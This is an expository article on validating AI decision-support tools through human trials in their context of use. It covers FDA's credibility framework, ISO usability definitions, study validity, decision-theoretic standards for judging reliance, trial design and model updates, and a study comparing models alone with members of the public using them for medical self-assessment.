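# Validating AI Decision Support with Human Trials in Its Context of Use

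## What it means to validate decision support in its context of use

Decision support is any system that gives a person information or a recommendation but leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use it to flag possible diagnoses, courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing, and child-welfare agencies use it to rank incoming calls. Developers usually test the software by itself first, on cases with known answers. This measures how often the output is right, but not whether it helps people make better decisions. Validating decision support in its context of use means testing whether it improves the decisions of the people who will use it, on the cases they will handle, under their usual working conditions.

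### From the alert to the patient

Some decision support tools check a clinician's notes and warn of possible problems, as AI Consult does at a chain of clinics in Nairobi. For example, a clinician might see a child with a fever and a cough, write up the visit and prescribe an antibiotic. When she saves the note, a language model processes the text and returns a warning that the note has no breathing rate and that fast breathing is one of the main signs of pneumonia. Even if the warning is correct, the child benefits only if the clinician sees it, believes it and responds in a way that helps.

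Any of these links can break without any change in the AI's accuracy. The clinician may never see the warning, because it arrives after the family has left or sits behind a tab that she doesn't open. She may see it but not believe it, because she has already dismissed a dozen false ones that day. (The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.) She may believe it but do nothing because forty people are waiting, or she may type in a plausible breathing rate without counting, which clears the warning and improves the note. Even if she counts the breaths and changes the prescription, the child's outcome may not improve, because the pharmacy is out of the drug or because the child had a virus and would have recovered either way.

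Suppose 100 of every 1,000 notes contain a serious error and the model flags 80 of them. Clinicians see 60 of those warnings, believe 30 and act on 24, and 12 of those actions help the patient. A second clinic runs the same software but shows the warning before the patient leaves, so clinicians see all 80, and after some training they believe three quarters of them instead of half. If they still act on four fifths of the warnings they believe, and half of those actions still help, 24 patients benefit. The benefit doubles even though the model's sensitivity, the share of real errors it flags, is 80 percent in both clinics. If the model also flags one in ten of the 900 sound notes, clinicians get 90 false warnings alongside the 80 true ones, so some distrust is reasonable. Any harm from believing the false warnings would reduce the net benefit in either clinic.

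Usability engineers call several of these failures *use errors*, including the missed warning behind the unopened tab. The international standards body ISO, in *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. Such errors can come from a mismatch between the user, the interface, the task and the surroundings, and the user may not notice them. ISO prefers the term to "user error" because the older phrase blames the user.

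### The system and its context

Validation should therefore test the whole *human-in-the-loop system*, which consists of the AI, the person who decides, and the procedure that connects them. In the clinic, the procedure includes the threshold at which a warning appears, whether the clinician has to respond, and who (if anyone) reviews the case afterwards. A clinic that starts requiring a written reply to every warning has a different system, even if it keeps the same model.

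A system's *context of use* is the combination of users, decision, cases, workflow, equipment and organization it is intended for, together with the role its output plays there. The phrase comes from two fields that use it somewhat differently.

In usability engineering, the context of use is the circumstances in which people use a product. The first edition of ISO's usability standard, ISO 9241-11 (ISO, 1998), covered visual display terminals and defined the context of use as the users, their tasks, their equipment, and the physical and social environment. The second edition, from 2018, covers systems and services of all sorts. It defines the context of use as the combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment, and it adds technical, cultural and organizational parts to the environment. ISO defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified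 goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users reach their goals, and the accuracy of the software is only one contributor to it. Usability is therefore an outcome of use rather than an attribute of a product, as it is in ordinary speech. Under this definition, a vendor can establish that an alert is usable only by certain people, for a certain job, in a certain kind of place.

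A companion standard from ISO (2017) lists what a written description of the context should contain: the user groups and their characteristics, their goals and responsibilities, their tasks and the order of tasks, the environment, and any known problems or constraints. The order of tasks is easy to skip but matters a good deal for the alert. If clinicians at a clinic write their notes at the end of the day, every warning will come too late, and somebody could discover this by observing the clinic for an afternoon before paying for a trial.

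The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses "context of use" more narrowly. Its 2025 draft guidance for drug makers, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, defines the term as the "specific role and scope" of an AI model in answering a particular question. The role is the purpose of the model's output, and the scope covers how far that output settles the question and what other evidence is used to answer it. FDA adapted the idea from an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for physics-based computer models of medical devices, which was not written with clinicians' working conditions in mind. Decision support needs both this sense and the broader one, because how much an output influences a decision depends partly on who reads it and how much time they have.

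### FDA's credibility framework

FDA proposes seven steps by which a sponsor (usually the company developing the drug) can establish that a model is credible for one context of use:

1. Define the question of interest, meaning the specific question, decision or concern that the model addresses.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Develop a plan to establish the credibility of the model's output in that context.
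5. Execute the plan.
6. Document the results and discuss any deviations from the plan.
7. Determine whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The third step, assessing *model risk*, determines how demanding the later steps are. Model risk combines two ratings, which the sponsor makes independently. *Model influence* is the weight of the model's evidence relative to the other evidence on the question. *Decision consequence* is how significant the harm from a wrong decision would be, considering both its severity and its probability. The sponsor rates decision consequence without regard to how anyone uses the model. Overall model risk does depend on how the model is used, and FDA distinguishes it from any risk intrinsic to the model.

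Two hypothetical cases in the draft show how the ratings combine. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant was observed for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who will go home instead. The model's influence is high because it alone decides. The consequence of a mistake is also high because someone could have a life-threatening reaction away from proper treatment. The model risk is therefore high. Drug B comes in multidose vials, and image-analysis software checks the fill level of every vial. Wrong volumes can lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, which lowers the software's influence to low and the model risk to medium. By the same logic, removing the sampling would raise the risk even if the software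 stayed the same.

FDA expects more evidence as the risk rises. For some low-risk models, it may request only minimal information. For high-risk models, it may request everything on its list (the model's design, its training data, the independence of the test data, and performance with confidence intervals) and more, and it wants stricter criteria for acceptable performance. FDA gives no numbers for any of this and leaves the ratings to expert judgment and discussion with the sponsor. If a model falls short at step 7, the sponsor can test more rigorously or add development data, add controls to reduce the risk, change the modeling approach, or revise or abandon the context of use. The sponsor can also add other evidence so that less depends on the model.

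That last option may be less reliable for decision support, where the other evidence would be the judgment of the person making the final decision. In the vial example, the volume measurement is independent of the image software, but a clinician who has just read a warning is not independent of the warning. If she accepts nearly all warnings, the model's influence is high regardless of the workflow diagram. Evaluators can find out by watching what she does when a warning is wrong. FDA comes close to this point under step 4, where it advises sponsors whose context includes a "human in the loop" to evaluate the human-AI team as well as the model in isolation, but it spends only one sentence on this and gives no method.

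The framework applies to AI that produces information or data to support regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, which mostly means AI in drug submissions and manufacturing, so it does not cover the alert in the clinic. It also leaves out drug discovery, and FDA refers device makers to separate guidance. Bedside tools that meet the legal definition of a device belong to that device track, where FDA's expectations include usability validation. Policy on devices built on generative AI is at an earlier stage. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August and asked for comments. According to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a reply from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, the paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how consequential a wrong output would be. These criteria closely resemble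 influence and consequence, so the reasoning applies to bedside tools even though the drug guidance doesn't.

FDA has not finalized the drug guidance either. Henderson (2026), in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, reported that it was still a draft more than a year after the comment period closed in April 2025, and FDA's listing still labels it "Not for implementation". The timing of a final version, which would still be nonbinding, is hard to guess. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer had left. The article also quoted Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as the drug center's contact, as saying it was unclear who now leads FDA-wide work on AI.

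### Four ways a study can be valid

FDA's framework is for deciding how much evidence a use requires. To judge whether a particular study supplies that evidence, researchers usually use the four kinds of validity that the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell set out in 2002. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis et al., 2026) adapts them to trials in which some people get AI and others don't.

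*Construct validity* is how well a study's measure captures what the researchers want to measure. If reviewers grade the clinic's notes, and the alert prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, the grades will rise even if every child gets the same care as before. Gipiškis and colleagues warn about this for AI in particular, because AI tools can raise scores through fluency or length alone and can change the task under study.

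*Internal validity* is the degree to which a difference between groups is due to the AI rather than something else. If the clinics that volunteer for an alert also have the keenest managers, their better results may have nothing to do with the alert. AI adds further threats to internal validity because clinicians in the comparison group may consult a chatbot on their phones (an instance of contamination), and the vendor may update the model partway through the trial.

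*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds for other people, cases, settings and versions of the system. An alert that helps newly qualified clinicians in a busy city clinic may not help specialists in a teaching hospital. Gipiškis and colleagues advise treating any single study as informative about one specific configuration. Models change quickly, and the version being tested can easily be replaced before the trial ends.

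*Statistical conclusion validity* concerns whether the data are sufficient for the claim and whether the analysts interpret them properly. In a trial with 500 patients in each group and a death rate of 2 percent, an alert that prevented a fifth of deaths would reduce the expected deaths in its group from ten to eight, but chance alone routinely shifts the difference between groups by four. For novel causal claims, Gipiškis and colleagues set the significance threshold at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This is strict for live trials, which need about 70 percent more participants to meet it at the usual 80 percent power.

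Strength in one of these does not make up for weakness in another, and improving one tends to weaken another. Researchers who bring clinicians into a quiet room and give them all the same cases can hold everything constant except the AI, which is good for internal validity. But this also removes the queue, the slow computer and the empty pharmacy, where much of the chain breaks.

### Randomization and outcomes

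The standard way to protect internal validity is *randomization*, which uses chance to decide which patients, clinicians or clinics get the AI. If the groups are large enough, the keen managers will be split roughly evenly between them, as will all other characteristics, including unrecorded ones. The difference in average outcomes then estimates the AI's effect. Randomization does not protect against contamination or a mid-trial update, because these happen after the groups are assigned.

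A trial can measure the effect of having access to an AI or the effect of using it, and these differ when people ignore the AI. In a trial of access to an alert, the result includes cases where nobody opened the warning, which is usually what a clinic would want when deciding whether to install the alert. Comparing clinicians who heeded warnings with those who didn't would undo the randomization, since careful clinicians probably heed more warnings and also have healthier patients for other reasons.

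Researchers must also choose which outcomes to measure. A *process outcome* measures how well people did the work, such as whether the recorded diagnosis was appropriate. A *final outcome* measures what happened to the person the decision was about, such as recovery, death or rearrest. Process outcomes are quick to collect, and the AI's effect on them has had less chance to fade because they closely follow the clinician's action. In the invented clinic above, 24 actions helped 12 patients. Halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it, if the two measures are equally variable. Deaths are also rare, which makes an effect on them harder to detect. But using a process outcome assumes that better work leads to better results for patients, and sometimes the record shows work that was not done, as with the breathing rate that nobody counted.

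### Kinds of study

The main kinds of study differ in how much of the chain is real. In the table, consequences are real when the decisions under study affect an actual person. The last column separates three kinds of study that otherwise look alike.

| Kind of study | Real users? | Real cases? | Real setting? | Real consequences? | Does chance decide who gets the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test without human users | No | Often, from past records | No | No | Not applicable |
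| Online experiment with recruited participants | Rarely; mostly laypeople | Sometimes, from past records | No | No, apart from small payments | Usually |
| Professionals working through prepared cases | Yes | Past or invented | No | No | Often |
| Silent running (live cases, with the output hidden from those who decide) | No; they never see the output | Yes | Yes | None from the AI | No |
| Small study in live work | Yes, but few | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
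| Randomized trial in live work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Observation of a system already in use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

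## What a study must fix before it can show that AI improved decisions

Researchers usually want to claim that people made better decisions with the AI, or that they trusted it too much or too little. Both claims compare what people did with some standard of a good decision. If researchers leave that standard vague, the same data can support opposite conclusions. Randomization can show that the AI changed what people did, but researchers still need a clear standard to judge whether the change was an improvement.

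### What makes a decision good

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, built a definition of a decision problem out of statistical decision theory and information economics. It has five parts. In a clinic where an AI flags patients who may have a certain illness, they would be:

- *States*: the facts the clinician is uncertain about. Each patient is either ill or not.
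- *Actions*: the options open to her, which are to treat or not to treat.
- *Payoffs*: how good or bad each action is in each state. Treating a healthy patient costs something, and missing an ill one probably costs more.
- *Prior*: the probability of each state before she learns anything about this patient, such as one in ten.
- *Signals*: what she learns about this patient, such as a flag, and how often ill and healthy patients get one.

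Together these determine a best response. The clinician works out how likely the illness is once she has seen the flag, using Bayes' rule:

P(ill | flag) = P(flag | ill) × P(ill) / P(flag)

She then picks the action with the best average payoff at that probability. Hullman and colleagues use this best response as a benchmark to identify where people fall short, though they don't expect anyone to decide this way. A clinician may start from the wrong prior, misread the signal, revise her belief by too much or too little, or hold the right belief and still choose the wrong action. These failures need different fixes. A clearer display might stop her misreading the flag, but it won't help if she reads it correctly and doesn't know how much risk justifies treatment.

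The paper mainly argues that researchers can call decisions flawed only if they gave participants enough information to work out the best response, at least in principle. Participants who lack some of that information have to make their own assumptions. The researchers then can't distinguish someone who reasoned badly from someone who reasoned well from a different assumption.

### How missing payoffs turn a sensible choice into an error

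Suppose 10 percent of patients are ill, and we assign a loss of 5 to a missed case and 1 to a needless treatment. The AI has 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly leaves unflagged). Of every 1,000 patients, it flags 80 of the 100 who are ill and 180 of the 900 who are healthy. The table gives the expected loss, or average loss per patient, for three simple policies.

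| Policy | Missed cases per 1,000 | Needless treatments per 1,000 | Expected loss if a miss costs 5 | Expected loss if both errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Treat everybody | 0 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Treat those the AI flags | 20 | 180 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Without the AI, a clinician's best option is to treat nobody, which gives a loss of 0.50. Following the AI reduces the loss to 0.28. But if the two errors are weighted equally, following the AI raises the loss from 0.10 to 0.20.

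Only 80 of the 260 flagged patients (31 percent) are ill, so a flag leaves a good deal of doubt. If a miss is five times as harmful as a needless treatment, the clinician should treat any patient whose risk is above one in six, which includes those flagged. If the two errors are equally harmful, she should treat only when the risk is above one half, so she should ignore the flag.

Suppose researchers treat a missed case as five times as bad as a false alarm, and tell participants everything except this. A participant who assumes that all errors are equally bad will sensibly ignore every flag, because she will then be right for 90 percent of patients, while the AI is right for 80 percent. The researchers will nevertheless record that she rejected 80 correct flags per 1,000 patients and report that she under-relied on the AI.

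Researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake, paying participants according to the 5-to-1 costs but analyzing plain accuracy. The participants who responded best to the payments will then score 80 percent, ten points below those who ignored the AI, and will appear to have over-relied on it.

Leaving out the prior causes similar trouble. At 5-to-1 costs, someone who believes that fewer than 1 patient in 21 is ill should ignore the flags, while someone who believes that more than 4 in 9 are ill should treat every patient, flagged or not. Even a participant who knows everything about the task and reasons without error has an expected loss of 0.28, because the flag is her only evidence about whether a patient is ill. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend comparing people with the best attainable performance instead of with perfection.

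### How often experiments supply the whole problem

To see how common these gaps are, Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021 at computing and computational linguistics conferences. The framework didn't apply to 7 of them, mostly because the researchers had asked about matters without a right answer, such as whether a recommendation seemed fair or a song appealing. The other 39 drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants a well-defined problem, 7 in every condition and 3 in some conditions. Another 4 described their instructions in too little detail to tell whether they had.

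Payoffs were a particular weakness. Only 7 of the 39 studies used the same rule throughout to pay participants and to score their answers, and 14 paid a flat fee, so the payment didn't show participants which errors mattered more. Some studies also gave participants wrong information. Most often, researchers told them how accurate the model had been on earlier test data, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. Participants who noticed had to decide whether to believe the instructions or their own experience.

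The review covers a modest sample that predates the spread of chatbots, and two of its authors split most of the coding, conferring on the hard cases. It also addresses only one type of conclusion, that people's decisions were flawed. As Hullman and colleagues acknowledge, a study that randomly gives some people an AI and finds that they answer more questions correctly has still shown that the AI raised accuracy, even if it never specified the consequences of errors or the prior probabilities. Such a study hasn't shown that the people without the AI were biased, or that those who rejected its advice were wrong to do so. Claims about over-reliance and under-reliance from this period therefore deserve more suspicion than claims about average accuracy.

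### The objection that real decisions have no agreed payoffs

One objection to specifying penalties for errors is that real decisions rarely come with them. Clinicians and patients disagree about how many needless courses of antibiotics are as bad as one missed pneumonia. An experimenter who sets the penalty for a miss at 5 imposes one answer, and may learn only how people behave under a rule that nobody uses. On this view, it is more realistic to leave the penalties unstated and let participants apply their own values.

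Hullman and colleagues reply that participants who aren't told the payoffs won't necessarily act on the real ones. Someone choosing a flight for a family wedding cares about delays in a way that a paid participant clicking through twenty invented flights does not. The participant will have some goal, perhaps finishing quickly, but the researchers won't know what it is. Researchers who want realistic payoffs can first study what the people who make the decision value, then give new participants payoffs based on those values. They can also study how values vary, but they should then call the work descriptive and not grade anyone's choices.

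A related difficulty is that clinicians have professional knowledge and can see the patient as well as the flag. Hullman and colleagues suggest recording the person's own judgment before showing the AI's, so that the benchmark can account for both. This works well in an experiment, but a clinician who has already committed to a diagnosis may treat the AI's advice differently from one who sees the flag first. The result may therefore not carry over to a clinic where the flag comes first.

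The reply is convincing for laboratory experiments but less complete for trials in live work, where the payoffs are real and nobody has written them down. Staff there may not need to agree fully on the payoffs, though. In the example, following the AI is the best of the three policies whenever a missed case is between 2.25 and 36 times as bad as a needless treatment. Staff who would never agree that the ratio is 5 might easily agree that it lies in that range. Researchers can make such a check possible by reporting missed cases and needless treatments separately, rather than as a single accuracy figure, so that readers can apply their own weights.

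### Better than what?

Even with agreed payoffs, the claim that "the AI improved decisions" is incomplete until the researchers say what those decisions are being compared with. They do this by choosing an *estimand*, the exact quantity the study will estimate, defined by the population, the comparison and the outcome. Three comparisons are common, each suited to a different practical question. The table applies them to two invented clinics. In clinic A, the expected loss is 0.35 for clinicians alone, 0.28 for the AI alone and 0.31 for clinicians with the AI. In clinic B, which has stronger clinicians, the figures are 0.24, 0.28 and 0.26.

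| Person with AI, compared with | Practical question | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Should the clinic give its staff this tool? | Better by 0.04 | Worse by 0.02 |
| AI alone | Does having a person make the final decision help? | Worse by 0.03 | Better by 0.02 |
| The better of the two | Does combining them beat the best single decision maker? | Worse by 0.03 | Worse by 0.02 |

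If a clinician has to make the final decision, clinic A should install the tool and clinic B should not. Clinic B's vendor could truthfully advertise that clinicians with the AI outperform the AI alone, but that is not a reason to buy the tool. Neither clinic achieves human-AI synergy, the standard in the main meta-analysis of human-AI experiments, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either alone. A tool can be worth having without meeting that standard, as in clinic A.

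To estimate how the AI would do alone, researchers need its output on the same cases, a rule for turning that output into an action, and a way of knowing what would have happened under actions that nobody took. The last can be hard to get, since a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. If the benchmark is the better of the human alone and the AI alone, and researchers choose between them using the same noisy data they use to measure performance, they will tend to choose one that did well partly by chance. This makes the benchmark look stronger than it is.

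A study must also define "person alone". Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running *human uplift studies*, which measure how access to AI changes people's performance. The comparison groups in these studies had basic internet search, other software or human experts to consult. One practitioner said that a tool's effect is "always relative to something"; programmers, for example, had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants. If a trial forbids clinicians in the comparison group to use any AI, it estimates the new tool's benefit over a way of working that may be disappearing. Letting them use whatever they normally use gives an estimate of what the tool adds to current practice, which is usually what a buyer wants to know. Paskov and colleagues recommend describing the technology or workflow that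 the AI displaces.

These interviews are better evidence of which problems occur than of how often they occur. The team approached 53 experts and 16 took part, 14 of them from US institutions. The largest group of studies the experts discussed concerned biology and biological risk, not decision support.

### What to write down in advance

Researchers who choose the comparison or the outcome after seeing the data can nearly always find one that flatters the AI. Medicine's main defense is a pair of checklists: SPIRIT, which covers the protocol that researchers write before a trial, and CONSORT, which covers the report they write afterwards. Both have had versions for AI since September 2020. Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 15 items to the first (SPIRIT-AI), and Liu, Cruz Rivera and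 colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 14 to the second (CONSORT-AI). They surveyed 103 clinicians, methodologists, regulators, patients and others, and kept an item only if at least 80 percent of those at a final meeting voted for it. (DECIDE-AI is a separate guideline for small, early studies in live work.)

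The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) cover many of the same topics for trials in any field. Together, these documents cover six matters that researchers should settle.

A study must first fix who its users are. Gipiškis and colleagues want researchers to specify users' expertise in the subject and experience with AI, measure both before randomization, and balance the groups on them. Suitable participants can be too expensive to recruit, however. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that they had studied AI in legal work with law students because practicing lawyers cost too much. Another expected a complete novice to gain little from AI today, but perhaps much more after six months of practice. A trial of newcomers might therefore understate how much a tool will help once people are used to it.

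CONSORT-AI separates the criteria for including patients as cases from the criteria for including their data. A patient may qualify for a trial but have a scan too blurred for the software to read. If the researchers drop such patients from the analysis, their result applies only to a clinic where every scan is clear. They should say in advance what happens to unreadable inputs and who handles those patients.

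The *interface* includes what the AI displays, when it appears and what the user should do about it. For a skin cancer system that outputs a percentage, Liu and colleagues say the report should state the percentage at which doctors would remove the lesion. Gipiškis and colleagues advise giving the comparison group the same screen with the AI features switched off, and not bundling the AI with better software or extra training. This isolates the AI's contribution, but a clinic buys the whole package. A trial can address both by adding a third group, so that some clinicians get the alert, some get a fixed reminder to count the child's breaths, and some get neither. It can then show whether the package helps and whether a reminder without AI would have done as well.

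The *model version* should be the easiest item to record. Under CONSORT-AI, a trial report should state which version the trial used, whether earlier studies tested the same one, and whether it changed during the trial.

Gipiškis and colleagues want the *outcome* to be a single primary measure, or a combined measure with its weights fixed beforehand, and they want researchers to specify the smallest effect that would matter in practice. They also ask researchers to list how the AI might fail and how they would detect each failure, such as people not using the tool, passing on its errors, or making less effort because they have it. Without such a list, a trial that finds no effect is hard to interpret, because clinicians who never opened the warnings and clinicians who read them and disagreed point to different problems.

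Finally, a study must fix the *scope of its claim*. Gipiškis and colleagues offer a template that makes a result hard to overstate, because it names the population, the AI condition, the effect and its uncertainty, the outcome, the comparison and the period. A claim from an invented trial might read: "Among clinical officers at twelve city clinics, access to version 3.1 of the alert reduced serious treatment errors by 4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 6), compared with the same record system without the alert, between March and August." Anyone who wants to apply the result to rural clinics or to version 4 needs further evidence.

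### How much evidence is enough

Gipiškis and colleagues justify their strict significance threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims by arguing that, in a young field, early false positives could set bad precedents and researchers have many ways to analyze the same data. They allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials (those with plans filed publicly in advance) with more than 1,000 people per group. They also prefer to grade evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong rather than call it significant or not.

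One suggestion is to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when nobody has a better estimate. A simple two-group trial needs about 300 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 at the 0.005 significance threshold. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants in total. A trial of that size, split evenly, has less than a 25 percent chance of detecting even an effect of 0.4 at the same threshold.

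*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that, after trying a protocol on volunteers, the team concluded that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. They recommended a rich description of how AI changes people's behavior, arguing that regulators and designers don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs one unambiguous answer. That may be true of research into whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, but a hospital deciding whether to switch on an alert does have to say yes or no. Description is still valuable there, and Gipiškis and colleagues ask for interviews and screen recordings alongside the numbers to explain why an effect did or didn't appear.

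A strict threshold also makes more sense for benefits than for harms. If deaths rise in the group with the alert, researchers should investigate without waiting for a p-value of 0.005. Under the guidelines, they should report all harms in each group, whether or not the difference is statistically significant.

It is uncertain whether any of these documents improves trials. The paper that presents the 33 guidelines states that nobody has yet tested whether following them leads to better research. There is more evidence on CONSORT-AI. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) checked 65 randomized trials of medical AI against it and found that the median trial satisfied 90 percent of the items, although only 10 trials mentioned using the checklist. All 65 explained how the AI's output contributed to decisions,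 but only 20 percent stated the version of the algorithm and only 31 percent gave access to the full protocol. Those two gaps matter despite the high median, because readers need the protocol to check whether the researchers changed the outcome they measured midway, and the version to tell whether the system in the trial is the one on sale.

### When the model changes faster than the trial

A trial in live work can take a year or more to plan, run and report, and the vendor may update the model several times in that period. CONSORT-AI offers limited help. Researchers should report version changes under it, but the 2020 guideline deliberately excludes systems that keep learning from new data, citing a lack of known concrete examples in health care at the time.

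An AI model can change during a study without any announcement. A practitioner planning a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun refusing more requests under the same name, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If only some participants in the AI group receive such an update, the group is no longer getting a single treatment, and the comparison may be unsound. If everyone with the AI gets the update on the same day, the comparison between groups can remain fair, but it then estimates the effect of using a service that changed during the trial.

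Researchers can keep the AI system from changing during the trial by having the vendor guarantee a fixed version, as Paskov et al. and Gipiškis et al. recommend. This gives the clearest result, but the version tested may no longer be available when the results appear. Researchers can instead accept updates and make them part of the estimand, so that the trial tests the service as the vendor maintains it. They should then log the date of every change and keep randomizing throughout, so that each version has a comparison group from the same weeks. Without one, they could credit an update for better outcomes that were due to a mild flu season.

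A trial may have too few patients to distinguish the effects of two versions, even if each version has its own comparison group. If an update arrives halfway through, each version's comparison includes half the patients, and the uncertainty in the difference between the two effects is twice the uncertainty in the overall effect. Researchers would need four times as many patients to detect a difference between versions as to detect an overall effect of the same size. Most trials can therefore show whether the service helped over the year, but not whether the update made it better or worse.

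A trial's result may not fully apply to the next version of the model. An easy first step is to run the new version on the trial's stored cases and see where its output differs. If the advice is the same in nearly every case, the old result probably still holds. If it often differs, researchers can use the stored cases to check whether the new advice is more accurate, but not to learn how people will respond to it. For example, clinicians might trust a model more if it gives fewer false alarms, and then catch fewer of its remaining errors. Findings about the rest of the system may stay valid across more versions. If clinicians missed the warnings because they write their notes after the patient has left, for example, a better model won't fix that problem.

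Participants also change. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that the same participants would perform differently six months later because they had become more familiar with language models. Repeating a trial means recruiting people again, which costs far more than rerunning a benchmark on a new model.

Organizations can reduce that cost by building the comparison into how they release updates. Companies often introduce a new version in stages anyway, and one of the practitioners called this an underused source of evidence. If a chain of clinics randomly chooses which sites get the update first, the sites still waiting form a randomized comparison group for as long as the rollout lasts. Paskov and colleagues also advise policymakers to rely on several studies with different designs instead of a single trial, and to add forecasting and scenario analysis where the question changes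 faster than researchers can complete a study.

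## Tests without human users, and how far they predict results with them

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. The most widely used one in medicine, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams. Developers can rerun it on each new version of a model without recruiting anyone. But an exam question supplies all the relevant facts at once, which patients rarely do. To get closer to a real conversation, developers use a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays the person seeking help. They give it a description of a patient and tell it to chat with the system under test.

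### The case for testing without people first

Simulation allows tests on a scale that would be impractical with people. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports that a chatbot built to follow American Medical Association flowcharts did so correctly in 99.1 percent of 37,200 simulated tests. Simulation also lets researchers control who the users are. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of models that explain discharge instructions to hospital patients, spreads 320 cases evenly over 16 groups of diseases and balances the simulated patients' personalities and health literacy within each group. Recruiting real patients to match that distribution would be very hard. Developers can also test how a system handles emergencies without putting anyone at risk.

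The best argument for using these tests as a first filter is that a model that fails them will probably also fail with users, even if passing doesn't predict success. For example, a model that can't recognize pneumonia from a complete description probably won't recognize it from a patient's partial one, so the developer can drop it before spending money on a study with people.

### Three models, with and without people

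In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that do well when tested alone also help the public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and revised each one until they all agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each scenario, and the researchers pooled the lists.

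The team then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever other sources they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they considered relevant. The list of conditions counted as correct if any of them matched the doctors' list.

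When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. The control group, who worked without a model, had odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high as those of people with a model (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), although this still implies that the control group succeeded less than half the time.

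The choice of care probably matters more to a patient. People using the models chose correctly in fewer than 44.2 percent of cases, not significantly different from the control group, and all four groups tended to choose care that was not urgent enough. But the possible gain was smaller here, because the models alone chose the right level of care only 56.3 percent of the time, against 43.0 percent for participants overall. Even copying the models' best answers would have added only about 13 points. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* and found a similarly modest gap: accuracy ranged from 57.8 to 76.0 percent for language models alone and from 47.3 to 62.4 percent for laypeople alone.

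Bean and colleagues registered the human experiment in advance, but added the tests of the models alone and with simulated patients afterwards. They also replaced 98 participants whose model had failed to respond. If anything, this biases the results in the models' favor, since a real patient would have been left without an answer.

### How the right answers disappeared

The conversations show where the relevant conditions dropped out.

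| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Much of the first drop occurred because participants left out information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model could reply. One deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions.

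The models also made mistakes. In two of the conversations, a model started with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in the UK.

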